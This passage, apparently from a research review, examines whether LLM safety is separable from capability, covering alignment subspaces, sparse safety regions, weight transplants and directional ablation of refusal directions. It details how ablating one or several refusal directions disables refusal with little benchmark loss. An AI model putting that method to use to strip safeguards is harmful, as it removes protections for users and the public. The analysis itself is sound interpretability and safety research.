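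A developer may have to clean an update that contains both useful and harmful changes. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removing the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. As they removed more directions, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the top alignment directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random ones but reduced maths accuracy faster, so the targeted filter was worse than a random one.

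The tables for the mixed updates, labelled by the component kept, also weaken the slight evidence for a safety-specific effect. In Llama 2 7B, keeping a quarter of the directions gave a harm score of 1.91 whether those were the top directions or random ones. But in Qwen2.5 7B, the top directions still had an advantage over random ones (1.55 against 1.41).

These results matter for defences such as SafeLoRA, which projects fine-tuning updates onto the alignment update when the two differ too much, and SaLoRA, which keeps updates orthogonal to existing safety features. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the assumption behind such methods, not the methods themselves. They showed that a developer can't remove the harm from a mixed update and keep the new skill just by projecting the update away from the largest directions of an alignment update.

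### Overlap between updates and between activations

A safety subspace might still exist outside the top directions of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for one by measuring the subspace overlap between the alignment, maths and harmful updates. They expected the alignment and harmful updates to overlap most, because both change safety, though in opposite directions. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates never overlapped most. The largest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates in the aligned models, and between the maths and safety-tuning updates in the safety-tuned models.

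Differences in training could explain some of this ranking. In the aligned models, the maths and harmful updates started from the same weights, while the alignment update started from the base model. The maths update took 625 training steps and the harmful one only 125, so the harmful update probably contained more noise, which lowers its overlap with the other updates. Harmful and maths runs of equal length would make the comparison fairer.

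A parallel test on activations used 5,000 prompts each from a set of competition maths problems and two sets of harmful text, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. The maths and harmful activations again overlapped more than expected by chance, sometimes more than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. The results were similar with earlier tokens, and with harmless prompts designed to test refusal in place of the maths problems.

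The model may still represent harmful and harmless prompts differently despite these overlaps, because a direction and its reverse span the same line. Suppose the two kinds of prompt vary along the same 100 directions, but harmful prompts have the value +1 along one of them and harmless prompts have −1. The subspaces are identical and the overlap is 1, yet a linear probe can separate the prompts perfectly. The high accuracy of harm probes is therefore compatible with these overlaps.

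### Separable changes that overlap cannot detect

Ponkshe and colleagues state that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs". In an appendix, they claim more narrowly that successful steering along a refusal direction doesn't show that there is a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives fine-tuning. Their experiments support the narrower claim better, because their tests would miss two kinds of separable change.

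The overlap score can miss a small safety-specific change. Suppose the alignment update has 400 large directions that affect general behaviour and a tiny one that affects only safety. The maths update uses the same 400, and the harmful update uses all 401. The alignment update then has an overlap of 1 with both, because the score divides by the dimension of the smaller subspace. If the analysis keeps only enough directions to cover 85% of the squared size, it leaves out the safety direction.

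The other is a change that depends on the input. A weight matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx, and the tests compared only the output directions of each update. Let harmful fine-tuning change the weights by auᵀ and maths fine-tuning by avᵀ, where u and v are orthogonal. The harmful update adds a(u·x) to the output and the maths update adds a(v·x). Both additions lie along a, so the overlap is 1. But an input along u triggers only the harmful change and an input along v only the maths change, so deleting one update would leave the other intact. Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning redirects harmful inputs in particular, so an input-dependent change is a realistic possibility.

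Repeating the tests with input directions would be a simple way to check for such changes. So far, the evidence is against safety subspaces built from the largest output directions, the kind many defences use, but not against all linear subspaces.

### Sparse safety regions

Wei and colleagues had earlier argued that safety depends on sparse regions of a model's weights. They disabled refusal by removing under 3% of the weights, but other regions could also be necessary for refusal, just as cutting any one of several wires can break a circuit. Their experiments therefore don't settle whether different safety datasets lead to the same region, which is the criterion of convergent identifiability.

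Li and colleagues tested this criterion with four published methods and ten sets of harmful prompts. Nine sets were samples from the PKU-SafeRLHF collection, and the tenth was the set the method's inventors had used. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. They then removed every component that the same method rated as important for ordinary requests. The method for individual weights has two versions, SNIP and Wanda.

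| Method | Components selected | IoU of ten regions | IoU without utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Weights in an add-on module | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | Weights in an add-on module | 0.01 | 0.001 |

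The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a run of consecutive layers. All ten datasets gave similar evidence that such layers exist, but Li and colleagues couldn't locate their boundaries consistently. To find the boundaries, the method scales up a group of layers and looks for the point at which the model refuses the largest number of harmless requests. This point moved when they changed the requests.

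Li and colleagues call the overlaps low to moderate and conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. Compared with chance, however, the overlaps are enormous. If each of ten random sets contains a fraction q of the weights, their expected IoU is about

q¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)

The IoU expected by chance is about 10⁻¹⁹ for q = 1%. For Mistral, each region contained 20% of the weights, and even the IoU of 0.01 is tens of thousands of times the chance level for regions of that size.

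An IoU across ten sets can also be low even when the sets share most of their members. SNIP regions that contained the top 1% of weights in Llama 2 7B had an IoU of 0.29. If the ten regions are equal in size, the weights common to all of them make up between 31% and 80% of each region. The share is 80% if each remaining weight appears in only one region, and 31% if each appears in nine.

But random sets are too weak a baseline, because the scores depend on properties of the weights that have nothing to do with safety. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. Weight size is the same for every dataset, so a weight ten times larger than its neighbours will rank highly unless the prompts make its input about ten times smaller. Ten sets of cooking questions would probably produce similar regions too. SNIP multiplies the weight by the gradient of the loss, which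 varies more with the prompts, and its regions agreed less than Wanda's. This suggests that weight size inflates the agreement.

The fall in IoU after removing utility components fits this explanation, but some weights specific to safety may remain. If ten regions each have 100 weights, with 80 common to all ten and 20 unique to each region, the IoU is 80/280, or 0.29. If 40 of the common weights also matter for ordinary requests, removing them lowers the IoU to 40/240, or 0.17, close to the 0.18 that Li and colleagues found for SNIP in one setting. Yet two-thirds of the weights left in each region are still common to all ten. Researchers could test whether these common weights concern safety by applying the same procedure to ten datasets on an unrelated skill and comparing the scores.

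The regions depend on the choice of prompts. For SafeNeuron in Llama 3 8B, adding the inventors' dataset last reduced the utility-free IoU by 23.7%, while adding another PKU-SafeRLHF sample last reduced it by only 3.3%. With separate datasets for topics such as drugs and cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda regions overlapped more when the topics were more alike (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). The correlation was much weaker for SafeNeuron regions (0.12 to 0.28). At least for SNIP and Wanda, a "safety region" seems to partly reflect the subject of the prompts.

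### Transplanting safety-trained weights

Another way to locate safety in the weights is to copy weights from a safety-trained model into one without that training. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* with two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had received safety training. They tested the resulting hybrids on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

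In the pair built on Qwen, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals on 100 harmful prompts, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. Zong and colleagues infer that MLP weights carry most of the refusal behaviour. However, this architecture has about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, so the number of refusals per weight was similar. Copying the MLP weights also transferred mistaken refusals, producing 33 on 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained model wrongly refused.

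Zong and colleagues also divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that increased refusals the most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. But the blocks don't contribute independently. In the pair built on Llama, copying the eight blocks separately produced a total of 3 refusals on 30 prompts, while copying them together produced 21.

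In five of the six searches, adding safety-trained weights reduced refusals at some point. On one set of 30 prompts, the Qwen hybrid refused 24 with six blocks and 19 with all seven. On the larger set of 100, refusals fell from 64 to 61. The search may exaggerate these drops, because it picks the best of several combinations using the same prompts it reports scores on, while the complete set of blocks gets no such advantage. Hybrids also combine layers that were never trained together, which could disrupt refusal. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a weight change made up of safety parts that simply add together.

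### Training around capability gradients

A developer can try to stop safety and capability from interfering with each other during training, instead of separating them afterwards. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try this in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* by altering every step of safety training. A gradient lists how quickly a loss changes as each weight changes. If r is the gradient of a loss that measures some capability, a small weight change Δ alters that loss by about r·Δ. A small change orthogonal to r therefore leaves the capability roughly as it was.

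Sun and colleagues calculate one gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from truthful ones. They then remove the part of the safety gradient that lies in the plane spanned by these two gradients, and update the model with the rest. This is the same operation as directional ablation, applied to a gradient instead of an activation.

The method worked fairly well on Qwen2.5 7B. Ordinary safety fine-tuning raised the model's score for resisting harmful requests on the StrongReject benchmark from 44.8 to 90.5, but lowered its instruction-following score from 64.3 to 57.3 and its score on short factual questions from 3.3 to 0.8. With projection, the three scores were 87.4, 63.0 and 3.6, so the model kept its other abilities but was slightly less safe than after ordinary fine-tuning. When the training used preferences between answers, projection improved all three scores. Projection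 only partly protected Llama 3.1 8B after both kinds of training. Its instruction-following score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 without projection and to 57.7 with it.

These results show that safety training can avoid some damage, which is a much weaker property than separability. The method excludes only two directions at each step, in a model with about seven billion weights. If 9% of the safety gradient's squared length lies in the plane of those two directions, the remaining step is still 95% as long as the full gradient.

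The directions in which the weights can change without harming a capability also shift as the weights move. Suppose a capability is intact anywhere on a circle of radius 1 and gets worse with distance from the circle. A short step along the tangent barely leaves the circle, but a step of length 1 ends 1.41 from the centre. Ten steps of length 0.1, each at right angles to the current radius, end only 1.05 from the centre. The weights can therefore move a long way with little damage if the direction is updated at each step, even though no fixed direction stays safe.

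Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that the capability subspace changes during training. When they recalculated the two capability gradients every five steps of preference training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.35 on factual questions and 72.6 on StrongReject. When they calculated the gradients only once, it scored 1.50 and 65.1, close to the 1.57 and 63.6 it scored without any projection.

### Making the directions orthogonal

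Projection can hurt performance because it discards part of the gradient. In *Subspace Control*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with unlearning, training a model to forget hazardous knowledge while keeping its general abilities. The part of the utility gradient that projection would discard still improved utility when they used it alone. For small steps, this must happen whenever the utility and unlearning gradients aren't orthogonal.

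The paper's own method, SIFT, keeps the K strongest directions of both updates and rotates them just enough to make them orthogonal. For example, it turns the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) into about (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). Each new direction has a cosine of 0.89 with its original. Projecting the first direction out of the second would reduce the second's cosine with its original to 0.6. SIFT intervenes only in steps and components where the cosine between the two updates is below a negative threshold, which was −0.1 for safety training. These conflicts occurred mainly in the middle layers and early in training.

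In the unlearning experiment, the best K was 128 directions. Using 64 preserved utility but removed too little knowledge, and using more than 256 made both results worse. For safety training, Huang and colleagues used 192 directions out of about 4,096. Llama 2 7B's StrongReject score rose from 19.5 to 42.8, compared with 33.2 for a standard optimiser. The model also kept more of its general ability than with the standard optimiser, but still scored below the original on all five utility tests.

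In this method, the optimiser imposes orthogonality on the updates, so a good result doesn't imply that safety and utility occupied orthogonal subspaces in the original model.

### Starting from a safety subspace

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, use a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond differently to safe and unsafe answers, and combine the directions of those features into a subspace meant to represent safety. They then train a LoRA adapter, which changes each weight matrix by adding a product of two thin matrices, BA. Before training, they set the columns of B to the safety directions, because these columns determine which output directions the adapter can change.

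In Gemma 2 9B, 99.6% of answers were safe, compared with 92.4% for an ordinary adapter and 92.2% when training changed all the weights. The average score on four capability tests was also higher than for either alternative. The adapter had 0.19% as many parameters as the model.

Wang and colleagues argue that the autoencoder is needed because a difference in means can't recover a safety subspace with r dimensions. They prove that its error is always √(r − 1), while the autoencoder's error can be as small as desired. But a difference in means is a single vector, so it can't span several dimensions, and other methods could extract several directions from the raw activations. The proof also assumes much of the separability in question, because it requires safety features to differ between safe and unsafe answers while all other features have exactly the same average.

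Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that starting an adapter from the safety directions helps, but that safety doesn't have to remain within that subspace during training. In Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary adapter gave 87.6% safe answers, and starting from the safety directions raised this to 96.8%. Adding a penalty for activations outside the subspace lowered it to 95.2%. They also report that the subspace shifts during training. Starting the adapter from random directions of the same size would show how much of the benefit is specific to the safety directions.

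### Choosing an update and splitting one

The success of these training methods doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues' failure to filter harm out of a finished update. Sun, Huang and their colleagues choose among the many weight changes that could teach a model to refuse. In a network with billions of weights, many of those changes can do little damage elsewhere, even if no fixed set of directions is reserved for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues instead tried to use a fixed subspace to divide a single update that already mixed harm with maths.

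Safety behaviour is separable in the weights only if some subspace keeps its role after the model changes. To show this, a developer would have to identify the subspace once, from one safety dataset, and protect it while fine-tuning the model on new tasks. The model would then have to respond safely to other kinds of harmful request and learn the new tasks as well as an unprotected model does. Training around capability gradients can succeed without such a subspace, so its success is evidence only that some small changes to the current weights avoid harming capabilities.

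## What removing a refusal direction costs the model

Unlike cosines, subspace angles and CKA, ablation changes the network. It can therefore test separability in the causal sense, which is whether someone can remove refusal without damaging other abilities.

### Ablation cost

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation x its component along a unit vector r̂. Ablation cost is how much worse the model does on unrelated tasks after ablation removes the target behaviour, such as the drop in its maths score once it stops refusing.

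A short calculation shows where a cost could come from. Suppose a later layer reads some other feature by taking the dot product of the activation with a unit vector f. Ablation changes that reading by

−(f·r̂)(r̂·x)

The first factor is the cosine between the two directions, and the second is how strongly the input activates the refusal direction. With a cosine of 0.1, an activation that scores 7 along the refusal direction loses 0.7 from the reading, and one that scores 1.4 loses 0.14. An activation that scores 0 loses nothing, however large the cosine is. The measured damage therefore depends on the test questions as well as the geometry, and a benchmark whose questions barely activate the refusal direction will show almost none.

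Ablation cost is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the ablation reduced refusal. Removing an irrelevant direction does the model no harm, but it doesn't reduce refusal either. A model can also stop refusing because its responses have become incoherent, so *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts an ablation as successful only if the response no longer refuses and is still coherent. If 95 of 100 responses no longer refuse but 30 of those are incoherent, the score is 0.65.

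### Controls for a fair test

Removing any direction disturbs a network somewhat, so the loss of ability from removing the refusal direction needs to be compared with a control. The simplest control is to remove a random direction, but this usually changes the activations too little for a fair comparison. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. If the refusal direction accounts for 2%, removing it takes away about 80 times as much, so a larger loss of ability might reflect only the size of the change.

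A better control uses directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the refusal direction. The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. If the baseline is directions spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of −0.1 between two outputs is six standard deviations from chance. But they found that a typical cosine at least that strong was only about three standard deviations from chance when the baseline was the distribution of the layers' actual outputs.

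A fair control for ablation should match the total displacement on the benchmark's own prompts. Matching variance alone doesn't ensure this, because setting a component to zero also removes its average. If the component along one direction averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, ablation moves each activation by about 10. Along another direction with the same variance but an average of 0, ablation moves it by about 1.

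The test also needs several unrelated tasks, because a single benchmark may not measure the damaged ability, and small benchmarks are noisy. On a 400-question test, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a small drop or an unchanged score on one such test is weak evidence about whether removing the direction damaged the model.

### The single-direction result

In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that ablating one direction largely disabled refusal in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, with little loss on most benchmarks. The table shows the change in score after ablation, with averages calculated from the published results for each model.

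| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| ARC | School science | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| WinoGrande | Resolving ambiguous pronouns | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 |
| TinyHellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 |

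Outside TruthfulQA, only four of the 65 comparisons showed a statistically significant drop. Qwen 7B lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande. At the 99% confidence level the researchers used, chance would produce about one significant change in 65, so a few of these losses are probably real. But for most models, any loss was too small to distinguish from noise. A random-direction control would add little because there is almost no loss to explain.

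TruthfulQA is the one benchmark on which all 13 models got worse. Its questions cover subjects such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which the researchers point out are close to what models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the ordinary Llama 3 8B model rejected the premise, while the ablated version suggested reasons for a cover-up. Rejecting a false premise resembles refusing a request, so it's debatable whether TruthfulQA counts as an unrelated task. If it doesn't, part of the drop reflects the intended loss of refusal rather than a side effect.

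The damage was also small partly because of how the researchers chose the directions. They computed many candidates for each model and discarded those whose removal changed its predictions on harmless prompts too much. They describe the work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction. Their results show that each model has at least one refusal direction that can be removed with little damage, but not that this is true of refusal directions in general.

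### How the direction was estimated

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether a better estimate of the refusal direction could reduce the drop in TruthfulQA performance caused by ablating it. They compared the standard difference-in-means direction with one found by numerical optimisation, which penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. Ablating the optimised direction removed refusal about as well as ablating the standard one.

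| Model | TruthfulQA before ablation | Standard direction removed | Optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Removing the standard direction lowered these models' scores by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the optimised direction. The reduction in loss averaged 40% and ranged from a tenth in Qwen 2.5 3B to three-fifths in Qwen 2.5 14B. Some of the individual differences are within the noise, but the loss was smaller with the optimised direction in all seven models.

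A good part of the original damage therefore came from how the direction was estimated. A difference in means picks up everything that distinguishes the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, including their subject and tone, and ablation removes all of it. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, ablating most candidate difference-in-means directions had side effects too large for the ablation to count as a success.

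The performance loss from removing one particular direction is therefore only an upper limit on the loss required to remove refusal, because removing a different direction might do less damage. The remaining 3.1 points might reflect a real dependence between refusing and answering truthfully, or a better search might reduce them further.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so whether they refuse can be determined at many more points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) measured ablation cost in four open models. Three were trained to reason by imitating a larger model, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, by reinforcement learning.

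Ablation cut the share of 487 test prompts that GPT-OSS-20B mostly refused from 93% to 4%, and the share that Qwen3-8B mostly refused from 60% to 8%. But the models also got worse at harmless reasoning tasks. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested each model on AIME 2025 (competition maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (difficult general reasoning). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score.

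The error bars in these results show one standard error, so many of the individual drops are uncertain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. If a model attempts each once and solves half, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, while a 10% relative drop from that score is only 5 points. The overall pattern is stronger evidence of a decline. If ablation had no effect and the 12 comparisons were independent, scores would fall in 10 or more of them only about 2% of the time. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because each model's three tests share one ablated direction, but some general decline seems likely.

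Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general capabilities less cleanly in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. They may be right, but their benchmark comparison has no control direction, and ablation could lower reasoning models' scores more just because their answers are longer. Suppose ablation adds a 1-in-50,000 chance at each token of a mistake that makes the answer wrong. A chat model's 100-token answer would then fail an extra 0.2% of the time, while a reasoning model's answer with a 5,000-token chain of thought would fail about an extra 10% of the time.

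The damage also depended on how the direction was estimated. Without intervention, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 2.4% of its chains of thought on a set of harmful prompts. Ablating a direction computed from the chain of thought raised this to 4.1%, but using one computed from the end of the prompt raised it to 39.9%, and some outputs got stuck in loops or turned into gibberish. Almost all the outputs that did finish complied with the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues counted unfinished outputs as failures because a score based only on finished ones would have missed most of the damage.

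### Refusals for other reasons

Joad and colleagues, who found that the directions for 11 kinds of refusal formed two clusters, also tested whether ablating a safety direction in Gemma 2 9B removes the kinds of refusal that don't concern safety. For each of these kinds, they used 47 prompts that the model had refused before the ablation.

Safety refusals almost disappeared, with at most 15% surviving in any category and none in three of them. Refusals for other reasons survived more often, at 34% for incomplete requests and 45% in each of the other three categories. With 47 prompts per category, these last two figures each have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the difference between safety refusals and the others is clear. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B showed a similar pattern, but Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts by Gemma's behaviour, so either of the other models may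 have answered some of them even before the ablation.

Joad and colleagues emphasise the refusals that remained, which suggest that the model can also refuse in ways that don't depend on the safety direction. But Gemma lost more than half of its non-safety refusals, which is also an ablation cost. A model that no longer responds that it can't see an attachment may generate false contents for it instead, and a maths or general-knowledge benchmark wouldn't detect the change. The refusal rates don't show whether the new answers were fabricated or were sensible requests for clarification.

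They also ablated a separate direction for each of the 11 kinds and tested each ablation on the same pool of refused prompts. In Gemma, the most effective direction, the one for assistance with crime, stopped only 14.1% of the refusals. The direction for hate speech stopped 0.4%, although the cosine similarity between the two was 0.92. Two directions with a very high cosine similarity can therefore still have different effects when ablated.

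Joad and colleagues infer that all kinds of refusal share a common core, because removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reportedly stopped between 70% and 87% of refusals in the three models. The 87% figure, for Qwen, is doubtful because an appendix gives the same figure for a direction computed only from safety prompts, while five mixed directions averaged 35%. Those five differed only in which prompts the researchers sampled, yet their results ranged from 17% to 64%. With so much variation, a single ablation is weak evidence of how a model organises refusal.

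### Why a measured cost can be too low

A report based only on ability tests such as MMLU and GSM8K would understate the damage from removing a refusal direction, because these tests can miss changes in character. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured how interventions on one safety-related behaviour affected others. Suppressing refusal most consistently worsened social behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and attempts to keep users engaged. This might be because the ablated direction represents more than refusal, or because declining a harmful request and disagreeing with a user draw on the same disposition.

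The network can also compensate for what it has lost. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then compared how much the score of the model's preferred next word fell with how much the layer normally contributed to that score.

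The score fell much less than the layer's contribution would suggest. Later parts of the network restored about 70% of the loss from removing a middle layer, so removing one that normally added 10 points would lower the final score by only about 3. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues warn that a weak ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

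Such compensation can begin in the next layer. Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous one wrote. They scaled one layer's contribution up and down and measured the response. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote something in the same direction as the missing contribution. The effect was strongest in the earlier layers.

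Neither experiment involved refusal, and both altered the output of whole layers instead of a single direction. Directional ablation at every layer is also harder to undo, because later layers can't write the missing direction back into the residual stream, though they could still carry the same information along other directions. An unrelated ability might use the refusal direction in the intact model and still survive its removal, so good performance after ablation doesn't show what the model relied on before. The same problem arises with monkeys whose judgements recovered while part of their visual cortex was still suppressed.

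Compensation can hide an ablation's effect on refusal as well as its cost. If later layers restore refusal after someone ablates a direction, the direction will seem to have no role in refusal.

### Why a measured cost can be too high

Ablation can also damage abilities that never depended on the direction, by giving later layers activations unlike any in training. The clearest evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which compared removing each activation's component along the refusal direction with subtracting one fixed vector along that direction from every activation. In Llama 3 8B, both methods reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%.

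Ablation and subtraction had very different side effects. The researchers measured each model's prediction error on harmless answers it had written before the intervention. Averaged over the 13 models, the error was 0.19 without any intervention, 0.21 after ablation and 0.50 after subtraction. The increase was about 13 times as large for subtraction as for ablation. A small increase need not mean lost ability, because almost any change to a model raises its error on text written by the original version.

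The three-dimensional toy model from the beginning shows why. Harmless activations averaged 1.4 along the refusal direction and harmful ones 6.4. Subtracting the difference of 5 moves the harmful average to 1.4, the usual harmless average, but it also moves the harmless average to −3.6, where no ordinary prompt would be. Ablation sets both to 0, which is only slightly outside the usual range for harmless prompts. The direction and its role in the model are the same in both cases, so the extra damage from subtraction can't be evidence that refusal is more entangled with other abilities.

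If a model's harmless activations average far from zero along the refusal direction, ablation shifts them all as a group, which can itself lower benchmark scores. Researchers can check for this by fixing the component at its average over the benchmark's questions instead of at zero. This removes the same differences between questions without shifting the activations as a group. If the scores recover, the model didn't need the information along that direction to answer the questions.

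### What a low cost implies

If removing a refusal direction stops a model from refusing and doesn't impair its other abilities on a broad set of tests, refusal is causally separable from the abilities tested. This result matters to anyone releasing a model's weights, but it doesn't show how much of the model's processing refusal shares with other abilities.

The reason is the one-way dependence described at the start. If safety and capability share every step except the last, removing that step barely reduces capability. We would expect the same result from a network with an entirely separate safety system, so we can't use a small loss to distinguish the two.

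Even if removing a refusal direction barely affects the model's other abilities, changing those abilities could still affect refusal. For example, altering the model's knowledge of chemistry might change which chemistry questions it refuses. The model may also have other means of refusing, since Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal.

Harder tests would use harmless questions on which the refusal direction is strongly active, such as questions about treating poisoning or the history of terrorism. The formula for the change in a reading suggests that ablation does the most damage on these questions, because the second factor is large. TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, may already be an example. Researchers could test this by measuring how active the direction is on each question and checking whether ablated models'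 new errors fall mainly on the questions where it is most active. If they do, average scores on school maths and general knowledge understate the damage in subjects where safety and capability are most likely to overlap.

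## Whether orthogonal directions can be changed independently

If a refusal direction is at right angles to a direction for some other ability, someone can change one without affecting the other at the layer where they make the change. Later layers can link the two directions, so the change may still affect the other ability.

### One layer and the next

Let v and r be orthogonal directions of length one, and let x be an activation. Ablating v leaves x − v(v·x), and the component of this along r is

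r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

because r·v = 0. The component along r therefore stays exactly the same for every input. If the cosine were not zero, the middle term would be the interference that overlapping features cause.

A single unit in the next layer can break this independence. Suppose an activation has components a along v and b along r. A ReLU unit, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, computes max(0, a + b − 1) and adds the result to both components. For a prompt with a = 1 and b = 1, the unit outputs 1 and both components rise to 2. Ablating v first sets a to 0, so the unit outputs 0 and b stays at 1. Ablating r instead leaves a at 1. Each ablation therefore halves the later component along the other direction, although it doesn't change that component at the earlier layer.

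The size of the effect depends on the prompt. If a is 3 and b is 1, ablating v reduces the later value of b from 4 to 1. If a is already 0, ablating v changes nothing.

A linear layer can also link orthogonal directions by copying one component into the other, as in the models of motor cortex. With the ReLU, the effect of changing one component also depends on the value of the other. Raising b from 0 to 1 increases the unit's output by 1 when a is 1, but has no effect when a is 0.

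Normalisation creates a weaker link between orthogonal directions, because it divides every component by the activation's length. If an activation has only two components, 3 along v and 4 along r, its length is 5 and its normalised component along r is 0.8. Ablating v reduces the length to 4 and raises that component to 1, which changes the input to a layer that depends only on r. But the change is usually small. If v accounts for 2% of the squared length, ablating it raises the other normalised components by about 1%.

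### Two orthogonal refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether orthogonal directions are independent in practice. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a direction that was exactly orthogonal to the standard difference-in-means refusal direction but also controlled refusal. They then ran 128 harmful instructions through the model, with and without ablating one of the two directions. At every layer, they recorded the cosine between the other direction and the activation at the last token.

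Ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers. In two more models, tested with a different set of harmful prompts, ablating an orthogonal refusal direction also strongly affected the standard one.

The experiment does not show how the two directions influence each other. One might feed into the other, or both might feed into a shared later stage. Late activations may also reflect the answer the model is about to give, in which case anything that prevents a refusal could weaken a refusal signal there. We would then expect any two directions that control refusal to affect each other. We would learn more about whether safety is separable from capability by running the same test on a refusal direction and an orthogonal direction for arithmetic.

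### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues responded by defining a stricter condition, called representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ)

Here x is the layer's normal activation, and x₋μ is its activation when the model runs with μ ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. Ablating one direction must not change how strongly the activations point along the other, even indirectly through many non-linear layers.

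Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that approximately met this condition with respect to the standard direction and to one another. Ablating any one of them reduced refusal more than ablating a random direction, although each new direction they found had a smaller effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together reduced refusal more than ablating one, and ablating four or more together had a larger effect than ablating the standard direction alone. Combining standard directions from different layers did not produce this improvement. They conclude that several independent mechanisms control refusal.

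Meeting the condition is not enough to support that conclusion. If the unit in the ReLU example instead writes its output along a third direction, which triggers refusal, then ablating v leaves b unchanged at every layer, and ablating r leaves a unchanged. Apart from the small effect of normalisation, the two directions are then representationally independent, but they both act through the same unit. For a prompt with a = 2 and b = 2, ablating either direction reduces the unit's output from 3 to 1, and ablating both reduces it to 0. So a larger effect from ablating both directions than from ablating either one doesn't show that there are two mechanisms.

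### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for regions of directions that control refusal, which they describe as cones. An N-dimensional cone contains every combination of N orthogonal directions with non-negative weights. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it.

The angle between two refusal directions is therefore weak evidence about whether both control refusal. The directions along the edges of a cone are orthogonal, while two random directions inside a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine of about 0.7.

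The ReLU unit that triggers refusal helps explain why negative weights are excluded. Its input is the sum a + b, and its output is zero unless that sum is above 1. For a prompt with a = 1 and b = 1, the sum is 2. Ablating a direction at an angle θ from v towards r leaves a sum of 1 − sin 2θ, so ablating any direction between v and r reduces the sum to 1 or less and switches the unit off. But ablating the direction halfway between v and −r leaves the sum at 2, because the activation has no component along that direction.

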